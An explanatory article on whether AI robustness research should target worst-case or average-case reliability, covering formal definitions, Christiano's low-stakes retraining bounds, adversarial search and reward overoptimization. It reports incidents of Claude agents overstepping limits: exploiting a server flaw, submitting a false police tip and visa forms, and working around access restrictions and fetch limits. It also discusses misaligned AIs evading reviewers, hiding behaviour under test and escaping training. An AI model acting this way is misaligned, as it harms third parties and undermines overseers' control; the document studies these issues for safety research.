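# Worst-case versus average-case reliability as the target of AI robustness research

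## What average-case and worst-case reliability mean

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep working when its inputs are unusual or chosen to make it fail. Robustness research can target either average-case or worst-case reliability. Average-case reliability is expected performance over a stated distribution of inputs. Ordinary benchmarks measure it by counting a system's right answers to a fixed set of questions. Worst-case reliability is performance on the most damaging input in a stated set, however unlikely that input is. A system can do very well on average and still do something disastrous on some input.

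Since about 2018, a number of researchers who worry about catastrophic AI accidents have argued that robustness research aimed at safety should target worst-case reliability. They say companies will pay for good average-case reliability anyway, but not for worst-case reliability. People use both terms loosely, so this section defines them first.

### Three quantities

Write *x* for an input and *o* for the system's output. Language models draw their outputs at random, so the same *x* can produce different *o*; write *M(x)* for the distribution of outputs that the model gives for *x*, and *D* for the distribution of inputs. Finally let *L(x, o)* be the loss, a number that measures how bad the outcome is. Average-case reliability is then a matter of the expected loss:

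$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; o\sim M(x)}\,[\,L(x,o)\,]$$

Nobody knows the data distribution *D* exactly. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) explains that standard training therefore minimises the average loss over *N* sampled examples, on the assumption that this average approximates the expected loss over *D*.

Worst-case reliability replaces the average over inputs with a maximum over a set *S*:

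$$\max_{x\in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{o\sim M(x)}\,[\,L(x,o)\,]$$

Here the choice of *S* does most of the work. If *S* holds every possible string of text, the maximum will be awful for almost any useful model and will tell us little. That is why *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), a paper on image classifiers, begins by specifying an "attack model", a precise list of the attacks that a classifier ought to resist. The usual choice for images is a set Δ of small changes δ to a picture. A classifier *h* then trains against the objective

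$$\min_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\, \ell\big(h(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where *y* is the correct label and ℓ the loss for a wrong one. This is a hybrid. It takes the worst case over tampering and the average over pictures, so even "worst-case" training in the standard sense has an average in it.

Tail risk is the probability that harm exceeds a stated severity τ:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D,\; o\sim M(x)}\,[\,L(x,o) > \tau\,]$$

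Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term more loosely, for any low-probability risk with potentially large consequences. The formula is closer to the one in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, where the quantity of interest is the probability that a detector labels an action catastrophic.

If *S* includes every input that *D* can produce, expected loss can't exceed worst-case loss, so a bound on the worst case also bounds the average. A bound on expected loss doesn't bound the worst case, but it does limit the probability of a large loss. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a loss of τ or more is at most the expected loss divided by τ. A low benchmark average may not limit the probability of disaster in the way a low true average does, because a few thousand questions will usually include no disasters.

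Robey and colleagues also propose an intermediate standard, which requires good behaviour on all but a small fraction ρ of the possible changes to an input. Worst-case training often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, and they argue that a few rare changes cause most of this loss. Ignoring those changes seems a sensible compromise when errors arise by accident, but it is a worse one against an opponent, who will look for the changes that were ignored.

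### Where a bad outcome comes from

Some bad outcomes start with an unusual natural input. Stop signs are the standard example. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists signs that are tilted, half hidden or made of LEDs, and signs that a car should ignore, such as one printed on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. None of these is meant to fool a car, but a stop sign can be unusual in many ways, each of them rare.

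Other inputs are bad because someone chose them to cause a failure. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows a picture of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. After a change of at most 0.0078 in each pixel, which no viewer would notice, the classifier is more than 99% confident that the sloth is a race car. Random noise is very unlikely to produce that change. The same group at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also searched deliberately for failures that need no attacker. They found that navigation agents that matched human performance on average got completely lost in some very simple mazes, which random sampling almost never turned up.

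The remaining source is bad luck in sampling the output. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests, worded without tricks, to five small open models with safety training. When the models always took the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. The researchers then drew 10,000 random answers to every request and found at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of the requests with Llama and 63.9% with Qwen. This is a demanding standard, because one bad answer in 10,000 counts as a failure, and failing it doesn't mean that either model usually misbehaves. But the two models had the same score when tested on one answer per request and differed by about ten points when tested on 10,000. A third model, Phi-4, had scored only slightly better on the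 first test, at 1.0%, but reached just 27.1% on the second.

### Two systems

Suppose a company must choose between two assistants. System A makes an ordinary mistake on 1% of requests and fails dangerously once in a billion. System B makes an ordinary mistake on 0.1% of requests but fails dangerously once in a million. The company tests both on a benchmark of 10,000 questions and expects the one it chooses to serve a billion requests a day.

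| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes expected on the benchmark | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that the benchmark contains a dangerous failure | 0.001% | 1% |
| Ordinary mistakes per day in use | 10 million | 1 million |
| Dangerous failures per day in use | 1 | 1,000 |

On the benchmark B wins easily, and the result is no fluke: 100 mistakes against 10 is far outside the range of chance. Ninety-nine times in a hundred the test will contain no dangerous failure from B, and it will practically never contain one from A. Engineers sometimes count reliability in "nines", which Hendrycks and Mazeika define as

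$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

for a success probability *p*. On ordinary mistakes A has two nines and B has three. On dangerous failures A has nine and B has six. A benchmark of this size can only see the first pair of numbers.

System A still has about a 63% chance of at least one dangerous failure on any given day. For *n* independent requests, each with failure probability *p*, that chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the aggregate risk, though its version lets *p* differ from request to request. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). System A meets the same figure per request, but at this volume it averages about one dangerous failure a day.

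The failure rates in the table don't determine which system has the better worst case. A rate of one in a billion could mean that one very rare request triggers the failure every time, or that every request has the same tiny chance of triggering it. The tail risk is the same either way, but the worst case is very different. Anyone who finds a request that always triggers the failure can cause a disaster at will, whereas if the risk is equal for all requests, an attacker can't improve the odds by choosing among them and can only keep asking. System A could therefore lose its whole advantage to someone patient enough to search for a request that always fails.

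### What expected loss gets right

Expected loss can still account for rare, severe failures. With the figures in *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an online discussion of rare failures, an event that costs $10 billion once in a million months adds $10,000 a month to an insurer's expected payouts. The same calculation works for the two assistants. If an ordinary mistake costs *c* and a dangerous failure costs *K*, the expected cost of a request is 0.01*c* + 10⁻⁹*K* for A and 0.001*c* + 10⁻⁶*K* for B, so A is cheaper once *K* is more than about 9,000 times *c*. If a mistake wastes a dollar's worth of somebody's time, B is the better product as long as a dangerous failure does less than about $9,000 of damage. A is better if dangerous failures kill people, and we can reach that conclusion from expected loss alone.

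The dispute is about whether anyone can put the right numbers into the sum. The first difficulty is that samples are finite. A tester who wants to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below *p* needs roughly 3/*p* trials in a row without a failure. That means three million trials to show that B's rate is that low and three billion for A's, though better estimators can reduce these numbers. Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, against billions a day in use. They stress that this gap hides failures even when the test questions come from exactly the same distribution as real ones. The difficulty is an old one. *Safety Cases* (2024), a guide to arguing that an AI system is safe, notes that far more cars are on the road than anyone has thoroughly stress-tested. The shortage of samples affects training as well as testing. According to *Estimating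 Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), minimising average loss leaves language models prone to very bad outputs on a small subset of rare inputs.

The inputs can also change. Suppose that A's dangerous failure occurs only when a user asks about a certain pair of drugs, and that a new treatment makes the question a thousand times more common. A's record now matches B's, though the model hasn't changed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, say they care about worst-case performance because a shift in distribution can make rare bad behaviour much more likely. An adversary is the extreme case, because the adversary chooses the inputs and *D* no longer matters.

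The severity of failures is no easier to estimate than their frequency. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) argues that people can misjudge both the likelihood of an event and its payoff even in an environment that never changes, so more data of the same kind would not correct the error. The scales that evaluators use can also be too narrow. In their tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, Rabanser and colleagues score a rule violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 for low, medium or high severity. The worst violation therefore counts four times as much as the mildest, whereas the choice between A and B in the example above depends on a ratio of about 9,000. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because, they argue, an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

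### The argument in four premises

With the terms fixed, the case for the worst case goes like this:

1. In high-stakes settings, where a single decision can be catastrophic, catastrophe comes from rare inputs or chosen ones. (In low-stakes settings no small number of decisions matters much, and a good average is enough.)
2. The market supplies average-case reliability.
3. Worst-case reliability does not come free as models become more capable.
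4. Research can improve it.

Therefore robustness research that aims to prevent catastrophes should work on the worst case.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped to develop the training of models from human feedback, argued for the first and last premises in 2018. He said that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough, because a powerful system that fails might do irreversible damage quickly. He wanted to prevent malign failure, in which a system keeps acting competently but towards a harmful end, and thought it neither necessary nor possible to rule out every ordinary mistake. He still considered the difficulty of the worst case one of the likeliest reasons why aligning AI systems built by ordinary machine learning might prove impossible. He was hopeful because several approaches, though they looked very hard, had not yet met a decisive obstacle,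 but this does not show that the fourth premise is true.

Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the market argument in 2021, writing that companies have reasons to make their systems partly robust but not to prepare them for rare events outside past experience. In a 2022 forum post, Hendrycks and others stated the claim about capability most plainly, writing that general progress in AI "barely" helps adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs that someone has searched for to make a system fail. They described research on adversarial robustness as progressing slowly, and cited Tesla, which had collected petabytes of driving data without solving the problem. The claim about capability is the premise that most needs re-examining, because much of the post's evidence concerned image classifiers and AI has changed a lot since 2022.

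The argument also relies on the idea of differential safety progress, which is progress that improves safety more than it improves general capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika defend this as a goal for safety research because a more capable system avoids more mistakes but can also do more harm. A researcher who raises a safety score only by making the model better at everything has therefore not clearly made anyone safer. They ask researchers to report how any new method affects both a safety metric and a measure of general ability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. If average-case reliability rises with capability, and companies are paying for it anyway, work on the average case will tend to fail this test, while work on the worst case has a chance of passing.

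Adversarial training, which means searching for inputs on which a model fails and training it on them, raises safety relative to capability partly by lowering capability. According to the 2022 post, it dramatically reduces image classifiers' accuracy on ordinary pictures. A company with a product to sell therefore has a strong reason not to use it.

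## When a single failure matters and when the average is enough

The first premise of the argument is about settings where a single decision can be catastrophic. Most uses of AI are not like that. A company whose system recommends films or drafts routine letters can correct mistakes as they turn up, and any one mistake is unlikely to do it much harm. In 2021 Christiano worked out that whether a setting is this forgiving depends on how much damage one decision can do and how many decisions a system makes before anybody can correct it.

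### The low-stakes setting

Suppose an AI system receives a long sequence of inputs and responds to each with an output, such as an answer, a purchase or a line of code. Christiano calls a setting low-stakes when all that matters is the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

To make this exact, he first defines the value of a single decision. Let *Uₜ(y)* be the expected utility, meaning how well things turn out overall, if the system gives output *y* at step *t* and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. An aligned system here is one of similar ability that makes the decisions its overseers would want. Assuming good behaviour afterwards isolates the harm that comes from one decision. The damage bound ρ is the most that any one decision can change the outcome:

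$$U_t(y) - U_t(y') \le \rho \quad \text{for every step } t \text{ and all outputs } y,\, y'$$

The other quantity is the retraining delay *k*. Developers can train the system on everything that happened up to step *t* before it has to make decision *t* + *k*, so a flaw that first shows itself at step *t* can go on causing trouble for about *k* decisions. (This ρ has nothing to do with the small fraction of changes that Robey and colleagues would ignore, nor this *k* with the count of nines.)

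The low-stakes goal is to achieve a total utility within

$$O(\rho\, k\, \sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned system would have achieved. The *O* means "at most some constant times". The product ρ*k* is the most harm the system can do before retraining catches up with it. And because √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the average loss per decision shrinks the longer the system runs.

Christiano's condition requires that all the world's AI systems together be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize resources from people, since otherwise the retraining might never happen. So the stakes depend on what a model can access as well as on the model itself. A model that suggests wording for an email is in a low-stakes setting, but the same model may be in a high-stakes one when it has the passwords to a power company's network.

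### Why retraining copes with change

The argument that retraining meets this goal starts with some bookkeeping. Write *y*ₜ for what the system actually does at step *t* and *y*ₜ* for what the aligned system would do. Since *Uₜ* assumes aligned behaviour after step *t*, the value of the actual decision at one step equals the value of the aligned decision at the next: *Uₜ(yₜ)* = *Uₜ₊₁(yₜ₊₁*)*. The total shortfall therefore splits into one loss per decision:

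$$U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

Suppose an aligned system would achieve 100 units over three decisions. If the real system loses 1 unit on its first decision, none on its second and 2 on its third, it ends with 97, and the shortfall of 3 is the sum of the three losses. This separates the combined consequences of the decisions into individual losses, none larger than ρ, that training can work on one at a time.

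Online learning, the branch of machine-learning theory in which a learner alternates between acting and getting feedback, already has bounds for such sums. The shortfall is called regret. For *k* = 1 and convex losses, stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, keeps regret to the order of ρ√*T*. This method repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters a little in whatever direction reduces the loss on some recent data. The bounds hold for any sequence of inputs, including one that changes character halfway through. That is why distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system trained on and those it meets in use, does so little damage here. When the inputs change, the system does badly for a while, developers train it on the new data, and each bad decision in the meantime loses at most ρ. If wrong answers about a newly popular pair of drugs lead only to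 a wasted trip to the pharmacy, the developers can wait for complaints and train on them instead of anticipating the question.

The proof assumes a convex loss, whose graph is shaped like a single bowl, so that moving downhill always leads towards the lowest point. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Christiano expects something like the bound to hold anyway. He argues that when training fails to find the best network, the failure handicaps aligned and misaligned systems alike, so the fair comparison is with the best system that training could have found. Any workable plan for alignment also has to explain why an aligned system is not much harder to find than a misaligned one, and that explanation would supply most of the argument needed to extend the bound to neural networks. He said in 2021 that the experiments he knew of broadly fitted this view,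 and that he would change his mind if the evidence contradicted it.

A smaller gap in the argument is that the usual theorems compare a learner with one fixed alternative, whereas Christiano's aligned system changes as the real one does. Another is that nobody can compute *Uₜ*, because the effects of a decision may take years to appear. He therefore settles for a system that does as well as the aligned one by the best judgement available at the time. This goal is reasonable, but it makes the whole argument depend on how good that judgement is.

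### What the bound is worth

If ρ = 1, *k* = 100 and *T* = 100 million, the bound is 1 × 100 × 10,000, or 1 million, ignoring the constant. If each decision puts one unit at stake, the total at stake is 100 million, and the system loses at most about 1% of it. In the table, *T* and the total stay at 100 million while the other numbers change.

| Most that one decision can cost (ρ) | Decisions before retraining takes effect (*k*) | Bound on the loss | Share of the total at stake |
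|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 million | 1% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 million | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 million | 100% |
| 100 million | 100 | 100 trillion | a million times the total |

In the last row, where one decision can destroy everything at stake, the bound guarantees nothing, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it also guarantees nothing in the third row, where a single decision can destroy only a millionth of what is at stake. A system in that position may still behave well, but the bound gives no assurance that it will.

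The bound is weak partly because of its form. For convex losses with delayed feedback, mathematicians have proved a better bound, of order ρ√(*kT*). It reduces the first row from 1% to 0.1%, the second from 100% to 1% and the third from 100% to 10%. Delay matters less under this bound, but ρ matters as much as before, and the last row stays empty.

### How long it takes to notice

Christiano's derivation assumes that developers can tell how good each decision was. In practice, someone has to notice a bad decision before developers can train on it, so *k* should include the time it takes to notice.

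Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), for example, describes four kinds of unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites and servers. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-fetching tool.

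One of the forms belonged to the Philadelphia police. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July when it reached a site that collects tips about unsolved murders. It filled in the form as a witness who remembered seeing someone near the scene. Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or "submit anything destructive", but did not forbid it to submit forms. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms that the company told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

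Anthropic had the record of the test but hadn't read it. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that a review of transcripts began in July with cybersecurity tests and only later widened to tests in which Claude was supposed to have internet access. A deliberate search can also miss incidents. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's system during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic found out in August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts had left out the relevant set, which the company came across while preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then filtered about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that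 the filter flagged, and found no other case as serious.

Delays like these greatly weaken the bound. If a fleet of agents makes 100,000 decisions a day, it reaches 100 million in a little under three years. With the worked example's *k* of 100, developers then have about a minute and a half to notice a mistake and retrain. With a delay of 72 days, *k* is 7.2 million, Christiano's bound is 720 times everything at stake, and the better bound for convex losses is 27%.

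Similar incidents seem to have occurred while the tip sat in the logs. Novaknown, citing other outlets' accounts of a *New York Times* report, says Anthropic's agents sent 20 visa applications through a State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. All were incomplete, and officials processed none of them. Nobody can say whether catching the May application would have prevented the others, and a long delay in catching it removes the chance to find out.

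The harm stayed small because ρ was small. Anthropic judged the real-world impact "minimal", and in Philadelphia the notification had gone to a spam folder, where no officer read it. The company is addressing both quantities. It has cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The cutoff limits what a decision can do, and the monitoring would shorten the delay. Rijo notes that Anthropic gave neither the number of incidents nor the share of test runs in which they occurred, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate. But Anthropic had every log and still took ten weeks to find one bad decision and about seven months to find another, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming a small *k*.

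### Learning without a first mistake

When a single decision can be ruinous, there may be no chance to retrain the system afterward. In *Learning with catastrophes*, Christiano (2016) proposed a goal for such cases and defined a catastrophe as an event that people would not accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 miles an hour on a residential street and hitting a pedestrian.

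In Christiano's set-up, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did, along with a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle can label any transcript as catastrophic or not. A human reviewer might be the oracle for a weak system, but Christiano thinks a powerful one requires a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training, because that system could do something terrible that looks harmless to a person. The oracle can also judge made-up transcripts, so training can begin before the agent has done anything in the world. Once the agent is in use, it has no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure.

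Two numbers then describe performance: the probability of a catastrophe, and the total reward if there isn't one. The goal is to do as well as the best policy, within some class, that never makes a catastrophic decision.

The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people can rightly expect the agent to handle them. The second condition, like the choice of the set *S* in the definition of worst-case reliability, limits which inputs count. Without it, the agent could fail the test on nonsense that no system could handle.

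If we could query the oracle without limit, the training would be simple. Before each episode, we would search every possible environment for one in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript, add any such transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and search again until we found none. Christiano says it is easy to prove that this process ends, provided the agent is a competent learner. Because the search continues until no catastrophes remain, the −1 doesn't have to reflect how bad a catastrophe is. This avoids one of the problems with expected loss, which requires someone to quantify the harm.

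The search takes exponentially long, so Christiano suggested training a second AI to look for catastrophes instead, though he didn't think this could work on its own. The framework also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever happens. A reader of the 2016 post objected that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything and the oracle judges only outcomes, then for any terrible outcome there is an environment that produces it no matter what the agent does. To make the problem solvable, one must either limit what the environment can do or have the oracle judge the agent's actions. The reader suspected that judging actions would come down to asking whether the agent could have known that something bad would follow. In that case the goal is an agent that never knowingly causes a catastrophe, which doesn't guarantee that no catastrophe occurs.

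*Online Learning 2*, a later attempt to formalize the idea, identifies conditions under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes, but notes that they look hard to meet. Someone must supply a hypothesis about where the catastrophes lie that contains at least a grain of truth, which may be very difficult. Training must also stay separate from use, and a system able to escape its simulated training environment would break that condition while it was still allowed to make mistakes.

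### Malign and benign failures

In 2018 Christiano distinguished malign failures, where a system competently pursues a harmful end, from benign ones, where it performs poorly because it meets something new that it can't handle. In a benign failure, the system may behave erratically or even serve an outside attacker, but it doesn't consistently favour a goal of its own over what people want.

A failure can be benign in Christiano's sense and still be deadly, as when a car mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow. He accepts that in a high-stakes setting benign failures could threaten humanity's survival, just as human incompetence could. Malign failures seem less likely to him, and he thinks it may be possible to avoid them on every input.

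Ruling out malign failures is a more hopeful goal than ruling out all mistakes because it requires much less of a system. The system doesn't need the right answer to every question; it only has to refrain from working skilfully against its overseers. A vast range of systems, including very stupid ones, meet that requirement on every input. Christiano also argued that a malign failure has to draw on abilities built by training, and that training builds only the abilities a system uses on its training data. Researchers might therefore find the mechanisms that could cause such failures by studying how the system behaves on data they already have.

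The boundary is not always clear. Suppose an AI predicts what a person wants and then searches every possible plan for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will find plans that exploit the error, and a misunderstanding becomes a powerful effort in the wrong direction. Christiano hoped the boundary would be sharper for systems designed to accept correction instead of pursuing whatever they take to be best, though he called this highly speculative.

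Some of Anthropic's October cases are benign failures, some are malign, and some fall in between. The police tip looks benign because, according to Anthropic, the model was only producing example content for its task. Anthropic calls most of the other behaviours "persistence", meaning that Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop. A model that extracts access tokens to query a state database without paying the fee is competently pursuing an assigned task by forbidden means. It isn't confused and hasn't adopted a harmful goal, so whether its behaviour counts as malign depends on how much harm those means can do.

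### Catastrophe through typical behaviour

A catastrophe may not require a rare failure. Christiano himself raised the main counterexample in 2021. He described a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of days and thousands of small steps, so no single AI decision could do much damage. But if people can't understand what the systems are doing, the situation can still deteriorate through many small steps, each too obscure for anyone to object to.

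*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a scenario in which AI helps law enforcement reduce complaints and make people feel secure. At first it does this by reducing crime, but eventually it does so by hiding failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. Legislation similarly becomes better at appearing to solve problems and worse at solving them. For a while people notice and improve the measures of success, but this eventually becomes too hard for human reasoning.

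When a system suppresses complaints well, its measured loss is low on typical inputs and may also be low on the worst ones, because it suppresses complaints in difficult cases too. Research on the worst case would make the system more dependable at suppressing complaints rather than at its intended task. The premise that a good average is enough in low-stakes settings therefore holds for the true loss but may fail badly for whatever people measure in its place.

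*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how AI could lead to catastrophe even if no individual system malfunctions. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's work, taxes and participation. The paper argues that as AI replaces those contributions, institutions will have less need to serve people, who could permanently lose their influence over them.

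Both accounts are weakest in their reliance on a slow decline. Over many years, people would have many opportunities to reverse it, so the accounts have to explain why nobody does. Christiano's explanation is that people lose the ability to see the problem, and the 2025 paper's is largely that they lose the power to act. Either would mean that *k* grows over time, until correcting a bad decision takes longer than anyone has. It is hard to say how likely this is, but it is coherent, and the argument for the worst case does not address it.

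Christiano argued in 2018 that the worst case might make alignment impossible, but in 2021 he chose to work on the low-stakes problem first. He thought finding a good objective was similar to finding a good specification for worst-case methods to enforce, and that nobody yet knew how to state precisely the half of the problem that concerns catastrophes. Someone who accepts this can agree with every premise in the argument for worst-case research and still think other work should come first.

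Catastrophe could also begin with behaviour that is common and recognisably bad. Suppose an agent works around restrictions in one task out of fifty. Anyone who reads 200 transcripts will probably see this several times, without needing adversarial tests or sophisticated statistics. If the developers release the agent anyway, because they are in a hurry or because each instance looks trivial, it may eventually work around a restriction that protects something important. Some of the October cases also involved repeated misbehaviour. In one test, Claude was instructed to fill in forms and stop before the final step. Novaknown quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude submitted the form by mistake "several times", expecting another confirmation page.

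Average-case testing is enough to reveal a habit like that, provided somebody reads the results, and ordinary training may be enough to weaken it. A developer that ignores its one-in-fifty failures would waste money by hunting for one-in-a-billion ones. A supporter of worst-case research can reply that a capable malign system would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected a test, so its good average behaviour in testing would reveal very little about the few occasions that mattered. That reply is serious, but it assumes the system is capable and ill-disposed enough to hide what it would do, which is a stronger assumption than the first premise makes.

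### Reasons for assuming the worst

The disagreement arises partly because people assume the worst for different reasons. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) lists six, which don't all support the same kind of research. He credits the researcher Mary Phuong with distinguishing between people who assume the worst because they expect it to happen and those who do so because they think the bad scenarios are the best ones to work on.

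Cryptographers design systems on the assumption that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that is secure under that assumption also works in easier conditions. This is also a good reason for AI researchers to study worst-case reliability, as long as the pessimistic version of the problem has a solution. But some researchers think that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible, and that assumptions based on experiments will generalise quite far.

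Another reason to focus on bad scenarios is that work can make more difference in them. Suppose the probability of success, *p*, follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of how far progress on alignment exceeds the difficulty of the problem. The benefit of a little more progress is then proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when the chances are even and about 0.01 when success is 99% likely. The same work therefore raises the probability of success about 25 times as much in the first case. By this reasoning, people who think disaster unlikely should plan for worlds that are worse than they expect, while people who think it more likely than not should plan for better ones. This argument concerns which worlds to prepare for and has no direct bearing on whether to test a model on typical inputs or on its worst ones.

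Shlegeris also considers how unlikely problems add up. He doesn't expect a terrorist to join the team that labels an AI's training data and poison it, but he can imagine perhaps a hundred problems about as plausible. If each independently had a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 63%. The same reasoning applies to the unusual stop signs that a driverless car must handle. However, the argument supports reducing tail risk, and a developer who removes half of the unlikely problems has made real progress even though the worst may remain. The planning fallacy, people's tendency to be too optimistic about their own plans, supports little more than a general caution about low estimates of risk.

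Bad results can also be likely because most of the possibilities are bad. Some researchers think that training could produce many more kinds of misaligned system than aligned ones, so it will probably produce a misaligned one. Shlegeris points out that this is a claim about frequencies. If half of the models gradient descent might find are aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one is about half. Gradient descent doesn't search for dangerous models, so the existence of a terrible one does no harm if training never produces it. A dispute over the claim is therefore a dispute about the distribution of models that training might produce. It makes sense to think in probabilities about which model training will produce, and Shlegeris admits that he had been confusing this question with the adversarial case until shortly before he wrote the post.

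The strict worst case is the right standard when something is optimising against the people in charge, such as a human attacker or a misaligned AI whose proposed actions a team of reviewers has to check. Even if very few of the AI's possible actions would be devastating, the AI will look for those few. Shlegeris thinks the only good reasons not to worry are that nothing is searching for such actions, that none exist, or that they are too hard for the searcher to find. Blocking most of an opponent's options achieves little, because a misaligned AI with ten ways past its reviewers can still use the tenth if they block nine.

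## How searching for failures makes rare ones common

If a system fails dangerously on one request in a billion in ordinary use, most people will never see the failure. But that rate doesn't apply to someone searching for the failure, who doesn't pick requests at random and can use the result of each attempt to choose the next one.

### Finding a one-in-a-billion failure

Suppose an input consists of 30 yes-or-no choices and exactly one combination makes the system fail. There are 2³⁰ combinations, or about 1.07 billion, so a random input has slightly less than a one-in-a-billion chance of causing the failure. Someone guessing at random needs about a billion attempts on average to find it.

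Now suppose each response also shows how many of the choices match the bad combination. The searcher can start anywhere, change one choice at a time and keep the changes that raise the count, which finds the combination in at most 31 attempts. The table also includes an intermediate case, where the searcher learns only whether each block of ten choices is right.

| What each response reveals | Attempts needed |
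|---|---|
| Only whether the system failed | about 1.07 billion on average |
| Whether each block of ten choices is right | at most 1,025 |
| How many choices are right | at most 31 |

Real systems rarely give such clean feedback. Choices interact, and changes that raise the score can lead to a dead end, so a real search may take far more than 31 attempts. But the failure is equally rare in all three rows, while the work needed to find it differs by a factor of more than 30 million.

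The searcher also has to find a failure only once. Suppose that a particular request always triggers the dangerous failure of System A from the earlier example, and that one in a million of its billion daily requests comes from someone who knows that request and sends it. System A will then fail about 1,000 times a day instead of once, as often as System B.

### Users, rival systems and training

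The most familiar searcher is a malicious user who wants something the developers trained the model to refuse. The user reads each answer and tries again. Time, money and the risk of losing the account limit how long the search can last.

A competing AI system, such as a bargaining agent or an opponent in a game, can make millions of attempts. If its operators have a copy of the target, it can also practise in private, where its failed attempts will go unnoticed.

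Training can also act as a search for failures, even when nobody intends harm. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, including bad answers that the reward model scores too highly.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research non-profit FAR.AI, notes that reward models give high scores to some gibberish. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is such gibberish and scores higher than any sensible answer. A model that gives a single random answer produces it 0.1% of the time. If the developers generate 100 answers and keep the one with the highest score, they get gibberish 9.5% of the time, and with 5,000 answers they get it 99.3% of the time. Choosing by score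 favours answers whose scores are too high, even though the model has no plan to deceive anyone, and the effect grows with the number of answers.

### How far training can go before it backfires

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measured this effect by letting a fixed "gold" reward model stand in for people. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised against those. The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the optimisation was still pushing up the smaller model's score. For reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that score well, the gain in the gold score follows

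$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the original, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and data. The curve peaks at *d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero when *d* is e times as large. Because the divergence is *d*², the whole gain is lost at e², or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak, if the formula holds that far.

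The problem also occurs with direct preference optimisation, a newer method that trains on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods of this type, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of people's, and found that the same formula fitted well. Correcting for the models' tendency to write longer answers did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

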